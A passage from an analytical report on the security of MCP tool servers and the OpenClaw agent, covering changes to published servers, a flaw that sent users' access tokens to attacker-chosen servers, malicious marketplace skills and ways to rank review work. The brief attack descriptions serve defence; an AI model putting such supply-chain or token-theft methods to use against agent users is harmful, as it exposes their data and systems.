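Among the servers that changed, half did so on the day they first appeared, and three quarters within a week. This delay runs from the server's first publication, not from a user's installation, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that had changed the same day. Many early changes are probably publishers correcting a new listing, and someone who installs the server a month later gets the corrected one. A reviewer with limited time could avoid some wasted work by waiting a week after a server's first release.

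Most of the 370 moved endpoints are probably routine changes of hosting, as Kraishan accepts, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that registries store each version of the tool definitions, publish a machine-readable list of differences, and treat a new host as a change that needs the user's consent. Until registries do this, a client could record the host and the exact package that the user first approved, and warn the user if either changes.

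This would also shorten the queue, because a reviewer who knows exactly what changed can examine only that, which usually takes much less time than reviewing the whole server again. Small changes still deserve attention, though, since a single added line made postmark-mcp malicious.

### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw went from a hobby project to mass use in about two months. The developer Peter Steinberger released it under an earlier name in November 2025, and by the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. The agent runs on the user's machine and can read files, send messages and run commands, so a flaw in it can expose almost all of the user's data.

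The first serious flaw to attract wide attention was CVE-2026-25253, which became public on 1 February. OpenClaw's control page took a server address from the link that opened it, connected to that server, and sent it the user's access token without asking. A user who clicked a malicious link could therefore give an attacker control of the agent. Version 2026.1.29 had fixed the flaw a few days before the disclosure, along with two command injection flaws, CVE-2026-24763 and CVE-2026-25157.

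The repair stage worked well for these three flaws because the maintainers controlled one program, and one release corrected it for everyone who updated. But the fixes came after the surge in users, who each had to install the new version.

The add-ons, called skills, were harder to control because anyone could publish one and no maintainer could repair them all. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, already listed thousands of skills, hundreds of them malicious, when automatic scanning began in February. OpenClaw could have required a scan before listing each skill from the start, which would have taken little work while the marketplace was small.

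### Who gains from publishing, fixing and counting

A developer can have an AI model write a server in an afternoon and list it the same day at almost no cost, and the registry checks only the name. If the server has a flaw, its users bear most of the harm. The publisher therefore has little reason to delay a release for a review, and nobody else has agreed to pay for one.

Maintainers have to fix the flaws that others report, and many work unpaid. A report gives them an urgent task, often with a deadline someone else chose, while a fix earns no money and can break other people's software. Abandoning a small project is a rational response, but it leaves no one who can release the next fix. People who report flaws could help by including a tested patch, as the researcher who found the git_add flaw in Anthropic's Git server did. Companies that build products on a free server could pay for its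 upkeep, which would usually cost them less than replacing it.

Security companies and researchers benefit from reporting large numbers. A headline about thousands of exposed servers attracts customers, and a high CVE count looks good in a paper. VulnCheck's criticism of Glasswing deserves caution too, since KIberblick points out that the post ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's own products. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because thousands of findings advertise the power of its models.

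This affects which numbers people publish, though it doesn't make them false. Counts of discovered flaws are easy to produce and keep rising, while counting working repairs requires someone to follow each case for months, and the result may be unflattering. KIberblick advises judging a scanner by how many of its findings get fixed, which would also give finders a reason to write reports that maintainers can use.

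### The case for reviewing by use and privilege

Reviewing every server may be the wrong goal. About half of the 14,353 servers whose code Kraishan scanned had no GitHub stars. Many are experiments that only their developers ever ran, so fixing a flaw in one of them protects almost nobody.

Attackers also use only a small fraction of known flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's findings and knows of attacks on two of them, or 0.45%. Its exploitation rate for all software in November 2026 was about 1.4%. If that rate applied to the 2,872 flaws in the earlier illustration, attackers would exploit about 40. On this view, a backlog of thousands is mostly harmless, and clearing it in order of arrival would waste maintainers' time.

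The exploitation figures are weaker evidence than they look. They include only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and an attack on an STDIO server on a laptop may leave no trace that a security company would see. Many of the flaws are new, and attackers sometimes take months to use one, as they did with Langflow. Some flaws were never attacked because maintainers fixed them in time. AI could also raise the rate by making it easier to write an attack for an obscure program. Nobody knew in advance which 40 of the 2,872 flaws attackers would choose.

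These objections are good reasons not to ignore the rest of the queue, but they don't justify treating every flaw alike. When reports arrive faster than repairs, some flaws have to wait, and order of arrival is a poor way to choose which. The expected harm from a flaw depends on how many people run the server, what the server can do, and how easily an attacker can reach it. For example, a weather server with 10,000 users might only be able to fetch forecasts, while another server has 50 users who have each given it permission to change their company's customer records. Ranking by popularity alone would put the weather server first, although a flaw in the other could do far more damage.

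Kraishan's warning that popularity is not a sign of safety supports reviewing popular servers first, because reviewers could leave them until later if they were reliably safer. In Kraishan's statistical model, stars lowered the odds of a serious finding, but popular servers also tended to be larger, and larger servers had more findings. Stars, age, size and the other visible features together explained very little about which servers had problems. A reviewer therefore can't predict from a listing where the flaws are, but can often tell where a flaw would do the most harm.

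Ranking servers by popularity would make reporting manageable. Kraishan's scanner raised a high-severity finding in 1,599 servers. At Padilla's pace, one person would need four and a half years to report one flaw in each. Only about 108 of those servers are in the most popular tenth, and the same person could cover them in 16 weeks. Removing false alarms first would reduce the number of reports further.

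Stars are only a rough measure of use, however. A hospital's internal server may hold a thousand patients' records but have only one star, so no outside ranking would find it. Organizations that run such servers have to rank their own installations, starting with those that can run commands, hold access keys or change important data. For public servers, the makers of host applications can help most, because a host has a record of which servers its users have installed and what they have allowed them to do. Even if these makers shared only totals for each server, without details about individual users, reviewers would know where to start.
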